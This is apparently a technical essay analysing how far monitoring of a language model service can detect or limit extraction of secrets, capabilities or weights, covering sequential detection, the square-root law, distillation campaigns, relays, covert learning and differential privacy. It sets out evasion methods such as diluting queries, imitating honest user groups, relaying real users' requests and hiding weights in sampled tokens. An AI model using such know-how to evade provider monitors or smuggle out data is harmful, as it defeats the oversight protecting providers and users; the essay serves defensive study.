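The provider can run its detector on test queries without that risk, but it still needs to know how much each one leaks. Jiang and colleagues consider partial leakage too hard to quantify, so they compare answers with a baseline of zero leakage. Their detector has an adjustable error rate, the share of leaking answers it should let through, which they set to 5% in most of their tests. They call these answers false positives, a term that usually means harmless answers that get flagged. They estimate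 the rate from answers to ordinary queries without sorting them by how much they leak, so it can't be used to tell whether an answer that leaks a tenth of a bit is a tenth or a hundredth as likely to be flagged as one that leaks a whole bit. Balashov and colleagues promise a comparison of fast and slow attacks but don't report one.

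## How much can leak when the detector remembers past queries?

When a detector remembers past queries, an attacker can delay detection by behaving more like an ordinary user, but then extracts less with each query. Under fairly general conditions, this leads to a square-root law, in which the total amount an attacker can extract at a fixed risk of detection grows with the square root of the number of queries.

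### How evidence adds up

The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, keeps a running total for each account and adds ln(P(x)/Q(x)) for every query x, with P for the attacker and Q for ordinary traffic as before. On average, the total rises by D(P‖Q) per query if the account belongs to the attacker and falls if it belongs to an honest user.

The provider raises an alarm when the total reaches ln(1/α), which is 4.6 nats for a false-alarm rate α of 1%. For an honest user, e raised to the running total behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game that starts with a stake of 1. The chance that this fortune ever reaches 100, the level that triggers the alarm, is at most 1%, however long the game lasts. An honest user therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the account, whereas with a memoryless detector that chance keeps growing.

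Khilar applies the waiting-time formula, ln(1/α)/D, with D measured per week instead of per query. At 0.1 nats of evidence a week, detection takes 46 weeks on average, and at 0.01 nats it takes 460 weeks, or almost nine years. An attacker who produces a tenth as much evidence each week can therefore continue about ten times as long, but the detector still catches them eventually.

This formula is an approximation. Khilar's appendix gives a fuller version for a test that can also clear an account, where β is the accepted chance of missing an attack:

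[ (1 − β) ln((1 − β)/α) + β ln(β/(1 − α)) ] / D

A provider willing to miss one attack in ten needs about 3.8 nats instead of 4.6, so at 0.1 nats a week it reaches a decision after about 38 weeks. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates is faster on average.

Real providers are slower, because the test requires them to know P and Q and they know neither exactly. Khilar notes that if ordinary traffic could follow any of several distributions, the provider can only count the evidence against the one closest to the attacker's. Khilar also describes a practical substitute that ranks each week's traffic against past weeks, which limits how much evidence one week can add. With 320 past samples, the most suspicious week adds 2.24 nats. Two such weeks add 4.48 nats, just short of the threshold, so even a blatant campaign is not detected before the third week.

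### Why the total grows with the square root

Suppose a small fraction μ of an attacker's queries are extraction queries, each of which leaks ℓ new bits, and the rest are ordinary. After n queries the attacker has nμℓ bits, so leakage is proportional to μ.

The evidence behaves differently. If R is the distribution of the extraction queries, the provider sees the mixture P = (1 − μ)Q + μR. Write r(x) = (R(x) − Q(x))/Q(x) for the relative difference between extraction queries and ordinary ones. Then

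D(P‖Q) = Σ Q(x) (1 + μ r(x)) ln(1 + μ r(x))

For small u, (1 + u) ln(1 + u) is approximately u + u²/2. The terms in u add up to μ Σ (R(x) − Q(x)), which is zero because the probabilities in R and in Q both sum to one. The attacker sends slightly too many queries of some kinds, which raises suspicion, and therefore slightly too few of others, which lowers it, and to a first approximation the two effects cancel. Only the squared terms remain:

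D(P‖Q) ≈ μ²V/2, where V = Σ (R(x) − Q(x))²/Q(x)

Now suppose the attacker wants to keep the total evidence below δ nats. Then nμ²V/2 can be at most δ, so μ can be at most √(2δ/(nV)), and the total leakage is

nμℓ = ℓ √(2δn/V)

Doubling the number of queries therefore yields only 41% more information, and doubling the information takes four times as many queries.

In the office example, 1% of ordinary queries concern project codes. The table shows what happens when an attacker raises that share a little and a provider runs Wald's test with a 1% false-alarm rate.

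| Attacker's share of code queries | Evidence per query (nats) | Queries until 4.6 nats | Extra code queries by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4% | 0.00072 | 6,400 | 26 |
| 1.2% | 0.00019 | 24,300 | 49 |
| 1.1% | 0.000049 | 94,100 | 94 |

Each time the attacker halves the excess, detection takes nearly four times as long, so the attacker sends nearly twice as many extra code queries before being detected.

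The square-root law requires that leakage shrink no faster than the shift away from ordinary traffic. This is true when extraction queries keep their full size and become rarer, but it may not be true when every query becomes weaker. The leakage of a noisy yes-or-no answer falls with the square of its edge over a coin toss. If a query's shift away from ordinary traffic falls only in proportion to that edge, the evidence available to the detector also falls with the square of the edge. The attacker then extracts the same number of bits per nat of evidence however weak the queries are, so using more, weaker queries doesn't help. Low-leakage queries therefore don't automatically produce square-root growth.

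### Hidden messages and covert radio

The square root law comes from steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent files. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, traces it to a 2004 empirical study suggesting that the amount a person can safely hide grows more slowly than the space available. He conjectured the law in 2005 and proved a first version in 2006. In his paper on batch steganography, he found that the amount a person can safely hide in a collection of images grows only with the square root of the number of images.

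The 2010 talk contains a simple version of the proof. An image consists of n independent pixels, each either 0 or 1. An untouched pixel is 1 with probability p, and a pixel that carries part of the message is 1 with probability q. The detector counts the ones. A message that occupies m pixels shifts the expected count by m(q − p), while the random variation in the count is proportional to √n. If m grows faster than √n, the shift outgrows the random variation, and the detector becomes arbitrarily accurate as the image gets larger. If m grows more slowly than √n, every possible detector eventually does little better than guessing.

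Pixels in real images resemble their neighbours, so independence is a poor assumption. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* extends the result to files in which each element depends on the one before. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* reports experiments with three real hiding methods, and according to Ker, the performance of detectors at the time followed the law.

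*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proves a similar theorem for a radio sender and a warden who listens for the signal. In n uses of the channel, the sender can reliably transmit a number of bits proportional to √n while keeping the sum of the warden's false-alarm and miss rates at or above 1 − ε, for any ε > 0 the sender chooses. Pure guessing gives a sum of 1. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, either the warden becomes almost certain to detect the sender as n grows or the receiver can no longer read the message reliably.

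For a weak signal, the evidence from each use falls with the square of the signal's power, so setting the power in proportion to 1/√n keeps the total evidence over n uses constant. Bash and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to convert this total into a limit on detection. If the total is δ nats, the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most √(δ/2). With a limit of 0.02 nats, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate therefore catches at most 11% of attacks.

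Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, extended the law to all channels with a finite number of signals, with some exceptions, and calculated the exact constant. The sender can transmit L√(nδ) nats in total, where

L = max [ Σ R(x) D(W(·|x)‖Q₀) ] / √( ½ Σ (R̃(y) − Q₀(y))²/Q₀(y) )

Here Q₀ is what the warden observes when the sender is silent, W(·|x) is what the warden observes when the sender uses signal x, and R̃ is what the warden observes when the sender chooses signals according to R. The maximum is over all R that exclude silence. As in the derivation above, the formula divides the information per signal by the visibility. For radio with Gaussian noise of any strength, L equals 1, so a sender limited to 0.02 nats of evidence can transmit about 14 nats, or 20 bits, in 10,000 uses.

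Wang and colleagues also consider a channel that carries zeros and ones and flips each with some probability, where silence looks like a stream of zeros. The constant peaks at about 0.94 when the channel flips 8.3% of symbols. It falls to zero at 50%, where no information gets through. It also falls to zero as flips become very rare, even though the channel then carries nearly a full bit per use, because the warden also sees the symbols clearly and the sender can rarely use the channel without being detected. An attacker is limited in the same way if the most informative queries are also the easiest to recognise.

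### Where querying differs from sending

The derivation of the evidence carries over easily to language models because it uses only the distributions that the watcher sees, whether of radio signals or of queries. The derivation of the leakage carries over if each extraction query adds about as much new information as the last. This is not true of repeated answers or of the attacker who tests lists of codes.

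An attacker querying a model has to supply the cover by thinking of each ordinary query, paying for it and waiting for the answer. Radio noise, by contrast, continues whether or not anyone transmits, and an image exists before anyone hides data in it. The provider can also inspect more than a warden can. It sees each answer and may know the secret, so it could in principle look for leakage directly.

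However, an attacker who reads the model's answers directly doesn't need to share a secret key with anyone. Bash et al. and Wang et al. assume that sender and receiver share such a key, and Ker notes that in steganography the key must grow at least in proportion to the message for the law to hold. This attacker only needs to keep the provider from predicting which queries matter.

The analogy is weakest on how well the watcher knows the background. In *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026), the warden subtracts every public signal it can track and tests what is left. The amount the sender can transmit is proportional to the variance of that remainder. By analogy, a provider that knows what each customer usually asks about can remove some of the variation that hides an attacker. If the provider halves the remaining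 variance, the attacker gets half as much from the same number of queries and needs four times as many to get the same amount.

But Ahmadi and colleagues assume that the warden knows the remaining variance, and they exclude permanent uncertainty about it. Such uncertainty can break the square-root law. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2019) report in their review, *Low Probability of Detection Communication*, that a sender can transmit an amount proportional to n with help from a jammer, a device that emits random interference. Exams, news and new products already make ordinary queries unpredictable without a jammer. Khilar found that the coordination among ordinary users doubled between two periods of the same chat log. If a provider cannot tell an attacker's small, lasting shift from a change in demand, the growth in leakage may therefore be closer to linear. The square-root law is best understood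 as a limit that holds when the provider knows its ordinary traffic very well.

### The campaign that is hardest to detect

Khilar applies the law to distillation. Let p be the share of ordinary queries that would be useful to the attacker, and suppose the attacker wants a larger share, c. The evidence per query is then at least

d(c‖p) = c ln(c/p) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − p))

The attacker reaches this minimum by sending the same queries that honest users send and changing only the proportion of useful ones. Relative entropy splits into one term for the proportions and further terms for any differences within the useful group and within the rest. For example, if the attacker's useful queries don't resemble those of honest users, that difference gives the detector more evidence. Khilar calls the distribution that keeps all the further terms at zero an exponential tilt of ordinary traffic.

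When c is close to p, the evidence per query is about (c − p)²/(2p(1 − p)). Over n queries, the number of useful ones that the attacker can add beyond the ordinary number is then about

√( 2p(1 − p) n ln(1/α) )

In the chat logs that Khilar studied, p was 1.48%. A campaign of 1,640 queries a week sends 19,680 in twelve weeks, and the same amount of ordinary use would contain 291 useful ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the formula allows about 51 extra useful queries over those twelve weeks, or about 103 over 48 weeks.

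The 291 useful queries create no evidence, because ordinary users would have sent as many. The square-root limit applies only to queries beyond that number. The number itself grows in direct proportion to the length of the campaign and would reach 1,165 over 48 weeks.

Adding 51 queries is not safe for the attacker either, because that is the number at which an ideal monitor would, on average, just reach its threshold. A provider could simply count the useful queries at the end of the twelve weeks. The ordinary count varies by chance around 291, with a standard deviation of about 17, so an alarm at 331 would have a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Adding 51 queries would raise the average count to 342 and set off the alarm about three times in four. To keep that risk at 10%, the attacker could add only about 17. Pinsker's inequality gives no useful limit on the monitor's advantage here, because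 at 4.6 nats its bound is above 100%.

This calculation assumes that the provider knows which accounts to watch, which makes a large difference. Khilar's detectors had to find the accounts first, and one campaign in which half of the queries were useful evaded every detector. With p at 1.48%, each query in such a campaign provides 1.42 nats of evidence, so an ideal monitor watching the right accounts would need little more than three queries to detect it.

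For a provider that doesn't know the accounts, Khilar derives another square-root law, which counts accounts instead of queries. Suppose a share q of all A accounts belongs to users who really work on the relevant task, and the attacker's accounts imitate them perfectly. The provider can then notice only that there are too many such accounts. Over w weeks, the attacker can operate about

√( 2Aq ln(1/α) / (w(1 − q)) )

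accounts before detection. In Khilar's data q was 0.25%. With 100,000 accounts and twelve weeks, this gives about 14 attacking accounts, among roughly 250 honest ones of the same kind. If each sent 33 queries a week, the average per account in Khilar's campaigns, they would send about 5,500 queries in all. Even if only a fraction were useful, the total could be far above 51. The number of accounts is low because honest users of this kind are rare, and it would double in a service with four times as many customers.

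### Queries that honest users never send

The rarer a kind of query is in ordinary traffic, the fewer such queries an attacker can hide. If useful queries made up 0.1% of ordinary traffic instead of 1.48%, the same twelve weeks would contain about 20 of them, and by Khilar's formula an attacker could add only about 13 more. If they occurred once in a million queries, the formula would give less than one. The approximation no longer works at that point, but a direct calculation leads to the same conclusion. There is a 2% chance that 19,680 ordinary queries contain at least one such query, so a provider that raises an alarm at the first one would catch every attacker who sends one, with a false-alarm rate of 2%.

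When Q(x) is zero, V becomes infinite because its formula divides by Q(x), and the allowed fraction μ becomes zero. Diluting the query with a million ordinary ones doesn't help, because they can't cancel evidence that no honest user could have produced. Wang and colleagues reach the same result for radio, where a sender should never use a signal that could produce an observation that is impossible during silence. On some channels this rules out every useful signal, so no covert communication is possible.

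In practice, a provider never knows that ordinary users send a given kind of query with a frequency of exactly zero. If the query is absent from a million ordinary ones, its true frequency could still be about three in a million (the usual 95% upper limit), so one occurrence is strong evidence of an attack but not proof. Even if an attacker sends something no honest user has ever sent, Khilar's ranking method would take about three weeks to flag them because it limits the evidence from each week.

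### How long total extraction takes

As long as the secret stays the same and the answers keep adding information, a detector of this kind only delays full extraction, because √n has no upper limit. If n queries leak a√n bits, extracting a secret with entropy H takes (H/a)² queries, so the time grows with the square of the secret's entropy. The table uses a = 1 for simplicity and assumes 1,640 queries a week.

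| Target (bits) | Queries at one bit each, no detector | Queries under the square-root law | Time under the square-root law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 30 | 900 | 4 days |
| 300 | 300 | 90,000 | 55 weeks |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 9,000,000 | 105 years |

A detector that hardly delays the theft of a nine-digit code can therefore make a long document impractical to steal. Halving *a* quadruples every number in the last two columns.

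The figures assume that the attacker decides at the start how many queries to send and spreads the risk evenly over them. An attacker who wants to continue forever with a fixed total risk must leak information more slowly. The total evidence is proportional to the sum of the squares of the fractions μ, and it must stay finite. If μ at query t shrinks like 1/√t, the squares add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so μ has to shrink slightly faster. With 1/(√t ln t), for instance, the evidence stays finite while the total leakage still grows without limit, roughly like √n/ln n. Ker (2008), in *Steganographic strategies for a square distortion function*, was the first to analyze the endless case for hidden messages. He found that the capacity is strictly lower than for a fixed batch, and that a range of strategies approach the best possible growth but none attains it.

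The protection this gives depends heavily on what ordinary queries reveal. Suppose p has Khilar's value and each useful query leaks one bit. If only the excess queries count, extracting 3,000 bits takes about 67 million queries, or nearly 800 years at 1,640 a week. If the useful queries that honest users already send also count, these alone supply 3,000 bits after about 200,000 queries, in a little over two years. The longer estimate applies to a project code, because honest employees ask about their own codes, which reveals nothing about the target. The shorter estimate is closer for a model's abilities, since an honest user's mathematics question can be as useful for training a copy of the model as the attacker's would be.

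## Can an attacker's queries look exactly like ordinary use?

An attacker's queries can match ordinary use exactly if honest users sometimes behave the same way. They can also differ from ordinary use in ways that no feasible computation can detect. In both cases, a detector with memory may have no evidence to accumulate across queries, and the square-root law then no longer limits the attacker.

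### When honest users behave the same way

A school class that starts a new topic in mathematics can look much like a distillation campaign, because dozens of accounts suddenly send similar problems. Khilar proves a limit on detection when the two look identical. Suppose a group of honest accounts appears in a given week with probability π, and its queries have the same joint distribution as the attacker's and are independent of everything else that week. Then any test with a false-alarm rate of at most α detects the campaign with probability at most α/π.

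The proof is short. Let G be the event that the honest group appears. A week with the campaign has the same distribution as an ordinary week in which G occurs, so the test flags both equally often:

Pr(flag | campaign) = Pr(flag | G) = Pr(flag and G) / π ≤ Pr(flag) / π ≤ α/π

The last two probabilities refer to ordinary weeks. The limit does not depend on how the test works, so it applies equally to a simple rule, a trained classifier and a person who reads every query.

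With α at 1%, a provider can catch the campaign at most 5% of the time if such a class appears one week in five. If it appears one week a year, the limit is 52%. If it appears less than one week in a hundred, α/π is above 100% and places no limit on detection.

Requiring an attacker's queries to have the same joint distribution as ordinary users' queries is much stricter than requiring each query to look ordinary. Thirty pupils with the same homework send many of the same problems. An attacker who doesn't want to pay twice for the same answer would send different problems from each account. Each problem might be one that a real pupil would ask, but the lack of repeats could reveal that the accounts are coordinated.

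The limit can also disappear over time. If π is 20% and honest groups come and go independently from week to week, the chance that one appears three weeks in a row is 0.8%. A provider that can recognise such a group could therefore flag one that stays for three weeks, with a false-alarm rate below 1% for that period. In Wald's test, each week of the campaign adds up to ln(1/π), or 1.6 nats, of evidence, for a total of up to 4.8 over three weeks. But if the honest counterpart is always present, like a company's support team, π is 1 and the detection rate can't exceed the false-alarm rate, however long the provider watches.

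Khilar's proof assumes that the attacker's group replaces the honest one. If both are present, the provider can count two such groups that week. Counting helps when these groups are rare. If a service has about a hundred of them a week, the number would vary by about ten through chance alone, so one more is practically impossible to notice.

### Requests relayed from real users

An attacker who writes queries has to make them both useful and typical of real users, which is hard to do in bulk. When Khilar had a small language model rewrite mathematics problems in the style of real users, only 395 of 5,000 passed as user-like.

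An attacker doesn't have to imitate users if they run a relay, which gives real people access to the model, passes on their requests through the attacker's accounts, and keeps the answers for training. Anthropic reported campaigns of this kind in 2026.

If each of a relay's accounts behaves like one ordinary user with no connection to the others, the accounts together look like a set of ordinary users. Every week has plenty of those, so the relay doesn't depend on a rare honest group that happens to behave the same way. A few hundred extra accounts among a million would not stand out either.

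In return, the attacker gives up control over what to ask. Only 1.48% of the queries in Khilar's chat logs were useful, and at that rate 100,000 relayed requests would contain about 1,480 useful ones. A relay is useless for extracting a secret such as the nine-digit project code, because its customers have no reason to ask about it.

Khilar did not simulate a relay and describes the match between the distributions of relayed and ordinary queries as an assumption. That assumption could fail if a relay mixes unrelated conversations by sending several customers' requests through one account, or if it forwards only valuable requests, which cover a narrower range of topics than real users' requests do. It could also fail if the relay's customers differ from the people who use the provider's service directly.

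One of Khilar's results suggests that an attacker's traffic can differ from ordinary use even when every query comes from a real user. Khilar built campaigns by drawing real users' queries at random and distributing them among the attacker's accounts. The most robust detector scored these campaigns above attack-free traffic about 88% of the time, although it never flagged them at its normal threshold. Khilar attributes the higher scores partly to how the accounts were assembled, because an account that sends a random selection of everyone's queries is less focused than any real person's. A relay that mixes its customers' requests might produce a similar pattern.

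### Queries that only seem random

In *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) describe a biologist who works in a laboratory where anyone can watch the experiments but wants to be the only one to learn from them. They point out that someone copying a model while its provider watches is in the same position. In their theory, the model is a function that takes an n-bit string and returns one bit, and the attacker can choose any input.

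Learning is called covert if an efficient program could fake the whole record of queries and answers without knowing what the attacker is after. The program may use only random examples, which are randomly drawn inputs with the model's answers. The real and fake records must be computationally indistinguishable, meaning that every detector that runs in time polynomial in n flags the two equally often, except for a difference that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n. The condition covers the entire record, so remembering earlier queries doesn't help the detector.

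The two distributions can still be far apart in relative entropy, and a detector with unlimited computing power could distinguish them. Wald's test would work if the provider could calculate the ratio P(x)/Q(x), but under the theory's assumptions that calculation takes too long. The guarantee also describes only what happens as n grows, so it doesn't give a maximum detection rate for inputs of, say, 100 bits.

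The method's security depends on a problem called learning parity with noise, or LPN. A parity function adds up a secret selection of the n input bits and returns whether the sum is odd or even. Anyone with slightly more than n correct examples can find the selection by solving linear equations. If some of the answers are wrong at random, nobody knows an efficient method, and cryptographers assume that none exists.

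The simplest algorithm in the paper learns a parity function, which reports whether a selected set of input bits contains an odd number of 1s, but sometimes answers incorrectly. Without a monitor this is easy, because an input with a single 1 reveals whether that bit is in the set. Such inputs are conspicuous, so the attacker hides each one by adding a mask that looks random to any efficient detector. The attacker builds the mask from random queries that it also sends to the model. Because parity functions are linear, the attacker can use the answers to these queries to estimate the mask's contribution and subtract it. Knowing its own function doesn't help the provider recognise the queries, since the attacker constructs them without using any answers.

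This version assumes that LPN is still hard when only about one answer in √n is wrong. It also assumes that the secret selection is random and contains about √n of the n bits.

### What the disguise costs

The mask contains its own noise, so the attacker can't subtract it exactly. Suppose n is 10,000 and the function gives a wrong answer 1% of the time. An undisguised query then reveals with 99% accuracy whether a particular bit belongs to the selection. After the attacker removes the mask, a disguised query gives the right answer only about 50.9% of the time, so it leaks at most 0.0002 bits. To regain 99% accuracy, the attacker needs a majority vote over about 17,500 such answers. The random queries used to build the masks double the total, so covert learning replaces each revealing query with about 35,000 that each leak little.

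Canetti and Karchmer also claim a result for decision trees, which reach their answer through a series of yes-or-no tests on the input. The tree's size may grow polynomially with n. This result needs a stronger assumption, sub-exponential LPN, under which LPN stays hard even for programs whose running time grows somewhat faster than 2^√n. By their analysis, the disguise multiplies the number of queries by roughly n^4.8, a factor that grows about 28-fold each time the input length doubles.

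The proof for decision trees in the September 2021 version has a gap. To decode an answer, the attacker multiplies it by (−1)^⟨s,r⟩, where s is the secret string behind the mask, r is a new random string, and ⟨s,r⟩ counts the positions where both have a 1. The proof requires this factor to be +1 slightly more often than −1. But the algorithm never uses an all-zero s, and for every other s, a random r makes the factor +1 exactly half the time, so the decoded answer is random whatever the model returned. The noisy-parity result doesn't use this step and is unaffected, but the decision-tree result needs a different way to decode the answers.

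Karchmer applied covert learning to monitoring in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023). Observational defences try to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. The main theorem covers models that a polynomial-size decision tree can represent. It shows that, if the sub-exponential LPN assumption holds, no efficient observational defence for these models can both meet a basic standard of openness to honest clients and stop extraction. A provider therefore can't reliably protect such a model by requiring every client's queries to look typical, even if the model is hard to learn from typical queries. The theorem relies on covert learning of decision trees, so it too needs an algorithm whose decoding step works.

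Karchmer also extends covert learning to some inputs that are not uniformly random. Each bit may have its own probability of being 1, but the bits must still be independent. This extension covers only functions that depend on a small number of bits, about log n.

### Why the proofs don't cover language models

These theorems do not apply to language models as providers offer them. Canetti and Karchmer make an attacker's queries indistinguishable from uniformly random strings, which hides the attacker only if honest clients also send random strings. People send language models sentences, in which each word depends heavily on the ones before it, so a random string would be one of the easiest queries to flag. The parity method also depends on linearity, and an attacker cannot add a language model's answers to two questions to get its answer to a third.

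In *Covert Quantum Learning*, Anand, Caro and colleagues (2025) write that the original model of covert learning has led to few new algorithms, and suggest this may be because its definition is strict and it requires hardness assumptions. They avoid those assumptions by changing what the learner can access, mainly to data from quantum measurements, so their results don't carry over to chat services either.

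Canetti and Karchmer call covert learning trivial when random examples are enough to learn the function, because the attacker can then send random queries. This trivial case may be the most important one for language models, because if ordinary questions are enough to train a copy, the attacker needs no cryptographic disguise.

An attacker who relies on ordinary queries needs more of them. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that answers "no" below some threshold and "yes" above it. An attacker who chooses each query to halve the remaining range can find the threshold to within 0.1% in about 10 queries. An attacker whose queries come from the natural distribution needs on the order of 1,000. Most of those queries reveal almost nothing because they land far from the threshold, where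 the attacker already knows the answer, but they also don't look like an attack. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that a defence that was fairly robust against chosen queries was not secure against naturally drawn ones.

### Evidence outside the queries

The theorems on covert learning cover defences that use only queries and answers, not those that also use payment records, network addresses, device data or the timing of requests. Khilar's bound of α/π holds for any kind of evidence, as long as π is the chance that an honest group matches the attacker in everything the provider can see.

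If the attacker's accounts share a payment card, the shared card is useful evidence only if honest groups rarely have one. Suppose honest groups with matching queries still appear one week in five, but only one in forty of them shares a card. Then π falls from 20% to 0.5%, and α/π rises from 5% to 200%, so the bound no longer limits detection. If half of the honest groups shared a card, as colleagues at a company might, π would be 10% and the provider could still catch at most 10% of campaigns.

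Khilar's study assumes that evidence linking accounts has already failed, because a determined attacker can remove many of the traces that connect them. If some traces remain, the provider may find only the accounts that share them. Suppose a shared card exposes ten accounts in a relay whose traffic exactly matches that of unconnected users. The queries from those ten accounts would not help the provider find the others.

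The timing of requests could help detect relays. For example, most of an account's requests might arrive at hours that are unusual for the country where its owner registered it. Khilar did not test timing, so we don't know how much it would help.

Khilar suggests that a provider can also intervene, by slowing down suspected accounts at random times and checking whether other accounts take over their work. The provider's own random choices determine the false-alarm rate for unconnected accounts, so the test works even if the queries look completely ordinary. However, an honest team that shares its work would react the same way. If such teams also send the same queries as the attacker, the bound of α/π applies again, with π now the chance that such a team is present.

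## What can stop extraction from ever completing?

If an attacker's queries look exactly like ordinary use, monitoring them doesn't help, and the protection has to come from the answers. A provider can slow extraction by making each answer leak less. Cutting the leakage per query to a tenth multiplies the minimum number of queries by ten, but the attacker can still get the nine-digit code. To stop extraction from ever completing, the provider has to keep the total leakage of all answers below the code's 29.9 bits, however many queries the attacker sends.

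### A leak that is 200 times slower

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who has taken over a server that runs a model. The attacker smuggles out the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by hiding pieces of them in ordinary answers.

A language model chooses each token, a word or part of a word, using random numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. If the provider records the seed, a separate trusted server can later repeat the choice and check that it gets the same token. The tokens don't always match, because rounding errors vary from run to run, but in the experiments only about 2% of tokens had more than one plausible outcome. A thief who wants to avoid detection can only pick tokens that the trusted server would accept. If the server would accept A different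 tokens at some position, that position can carry at most log₂ A bits of stolen data, which is zero when A is 1.

Rinberg and colleagues report that less than 0.5% of the hidden channel remained for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the four models they tested, which slows extraction by a factor of at least 200. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. They state the false-alarm rate as below 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract but as 10⁻²% (0.01%) in the list of contributions. If the rate is per token, an honest answer of 500 tokens would trigger at least one false alarm 99% of the time at a 1% rate and 5% of the time at a 0.01% rate.

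The experiments used 500 prompts from a public collection of chats, and the paper acknowledges that a thief might find prompts that leave more tokens open. But even if the 0.5% is right, it only makes extraction take 200 times as long. The weights stay the same, so the data leaked each day accumulates, and doubling the traffic halves the time needed. A thief who controlled 200 such servers, each with as much traffic as the first, could again extract the weights in about a day.

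### A limited number of private answers

Differential privacy comes from research on databases. Microsoft's *Database Privacy* describes it as a guarantee that a system behaves in essentially the same way whether or not any one person's data is in it. For a secret, the guarantee compares two possible values instead. An answer is ε-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring values s and s′ and any possible answer o,

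P(o | s) ≤ e^ε P(o | s′)

Protecting the whole code requires every pair of codes to count as neighbours. If only codes that differ in one digit counted as neighbours, the probabilities for two codes that differ in all nine digits could be a factor of e^(9ε) apart.

This definition limits the leakage of each answer. Take any one code and let Q be the distribution of answers when that code is the secret. The mutual information between secret and answer is at most the average of D(P_s‖Q) over all codes s, where P_s is the distribution of answers for code s. Write r for the ratio P_s(o)/Q(o). It lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε, and its average under Q is 1. The relative entropy D(P_s‖Q) is the average of r ln r under Q. Since r ln r is a convex function, this average is largest when r takes only its two extreme values, which gives

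D(P_s‖Q) ≤ ε (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) ≤ ε²/2

With ε = 0.1, each answer leaks at most 0.005 nats, or 0.0072 bits. By the chain-rule bound, extracting 30 bits takes at least about 4,200 answers. If each answer gets fresh noise, the per-answer limit holds whatever the attacker has already learned, even when only a few candidates remain.

At 1,640 queries a week, however, an attacker can collect 4,200 answers in less than three weeks. Fresh noise only slows the attacker. To cap what the attacker can extract, the provider also needs a stop rule that limits how many answers may ever depend on the secret.

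| Answers allowed | Maximum leakage (bits) | Attacker's maximum chance of naming the code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.002% |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 27% |
| 4,200 | 29.9 | 100% |
| No limit | 29.9 | 100% |

The 0.002% follows from the definition of differential privacy. N answers are jointly Nε-differentially private, so they can multiply the attacker's one-in-a-billion chance of naming the code by at most e^(Nε), which is about 22,000 for 100 answers. Beyond 207 answers this bound exceeds 100%, so the 27% comes from Fano's inequality.

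The stop rule has to count answers per secret, across all accounts. If it allowed 100 answers per account, 42 accounts could collect 4,200. But when all accounts share one limit, a single attacker can use it up and leave no answers for honest users.

Honest users also lose accuracy. At ε = 0.1, a private answer to a yes-or-no question about the code, with both answers equally likely beforehand, is right at most 52.5% of the time, which is useless to an employee who needs the code. Differential privacy works better when honest users want an average over many people, because a little noise can hide each person. But Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that if a database answers enough questions about groups of its n members with errors well below √n, an attacker can reconstruct nearly all of it. Preventing this in a database of 10,000 people would require errors on the order of 100 in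 such counts.

### Private training is a different promise

Balashov and colleagues discuss differential privacy mainly as a way to train a model. Private training uses the secret once, and all later answers come from the trained model, so the stop rule is built in. They fine-tuned a model on company documents at ε = 3 per document. If the guarantee holds exactly, all answers together leak at most 3.9 bits about a code that appears in one document, however many queries or accounts the attacker has. The usual training method allows a small chance that the guarantee fails. The limit also rises if the code appears in more documents, reaching 30.3 bits at seven, which is more than the code contains.

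In one test, an attacker trying to tell whether a text had been in the training data was right about 90% of the time without private training and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, with it. Private training also made the model sometimes give authorised users vague answers to legitimate questions.

Their theoretical claims are less reliable. They write that an answer leaks at most ε "under certain assumptions" and call this an oversimplification. This bound holds in nats under the definition above, but at ε = 0.1 it is 20 times looser than ε²/2 and gives a minimum of only 207 answers for the code. They also claim that the attacker needs "exponentially more queries (in ε)", which is backwards because a larger ε means less privacy. With fresh noise on each answer, the minimum grows like 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples it. With private training, no number of queries is enough if the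 cap is below the code's entropy.

Neither claim helps with a file that the office assistant looks up while answering. According to the paper's own table of defences, private training doesn't stop such leaks. *Auditing Private Prediction* (Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues) notes that a system can also apply differential privacy when it answers. Such a system consults the secret again for each answer, so it needs a stop rule.

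### Censoring information instead of sentences

Differential privacy treats all information about the secret alike. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes limiting only what helps an attacker answer a harmful question, measured by the attacker's gain in confidence in harmful answers. If the model convinces the attacker of something harmless and false, mutual information would count this as leakage, but the paper's measure doesn't.

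A mechanism provides (k, ε)-information censorship if the expected harmful leakage over k interactions is at most ε. This must hold for the most effective set of k queries and for every starting belief in a given collection. Checking every set of k queries is impractical, so Glukhov and colleagues start from a limit of ε on a single interaction and show that

leakage over k interactions ≤ kε + Σ I(answer j ; earlier interactions | target)

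where the sum runs from j = 2 to k. The extra term measures how strongly the answers depend on each other once the target is fixed. Suppose one answer contains the code in encrypted form and another contains the key, a random number of the same length. Each leaks nothing alone, so ε could be zero, but together they reveal everything, and the extra term is 29.9 bits. The term is zero if the target alone determines each answer. The mechanism can't simply check what a new answer adds to earlier ones, because the attacker may have received those in separate conversations.

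For a fixed ε, the limit grows with k, so this is also a cap only if something stops the attacker after k interactions.

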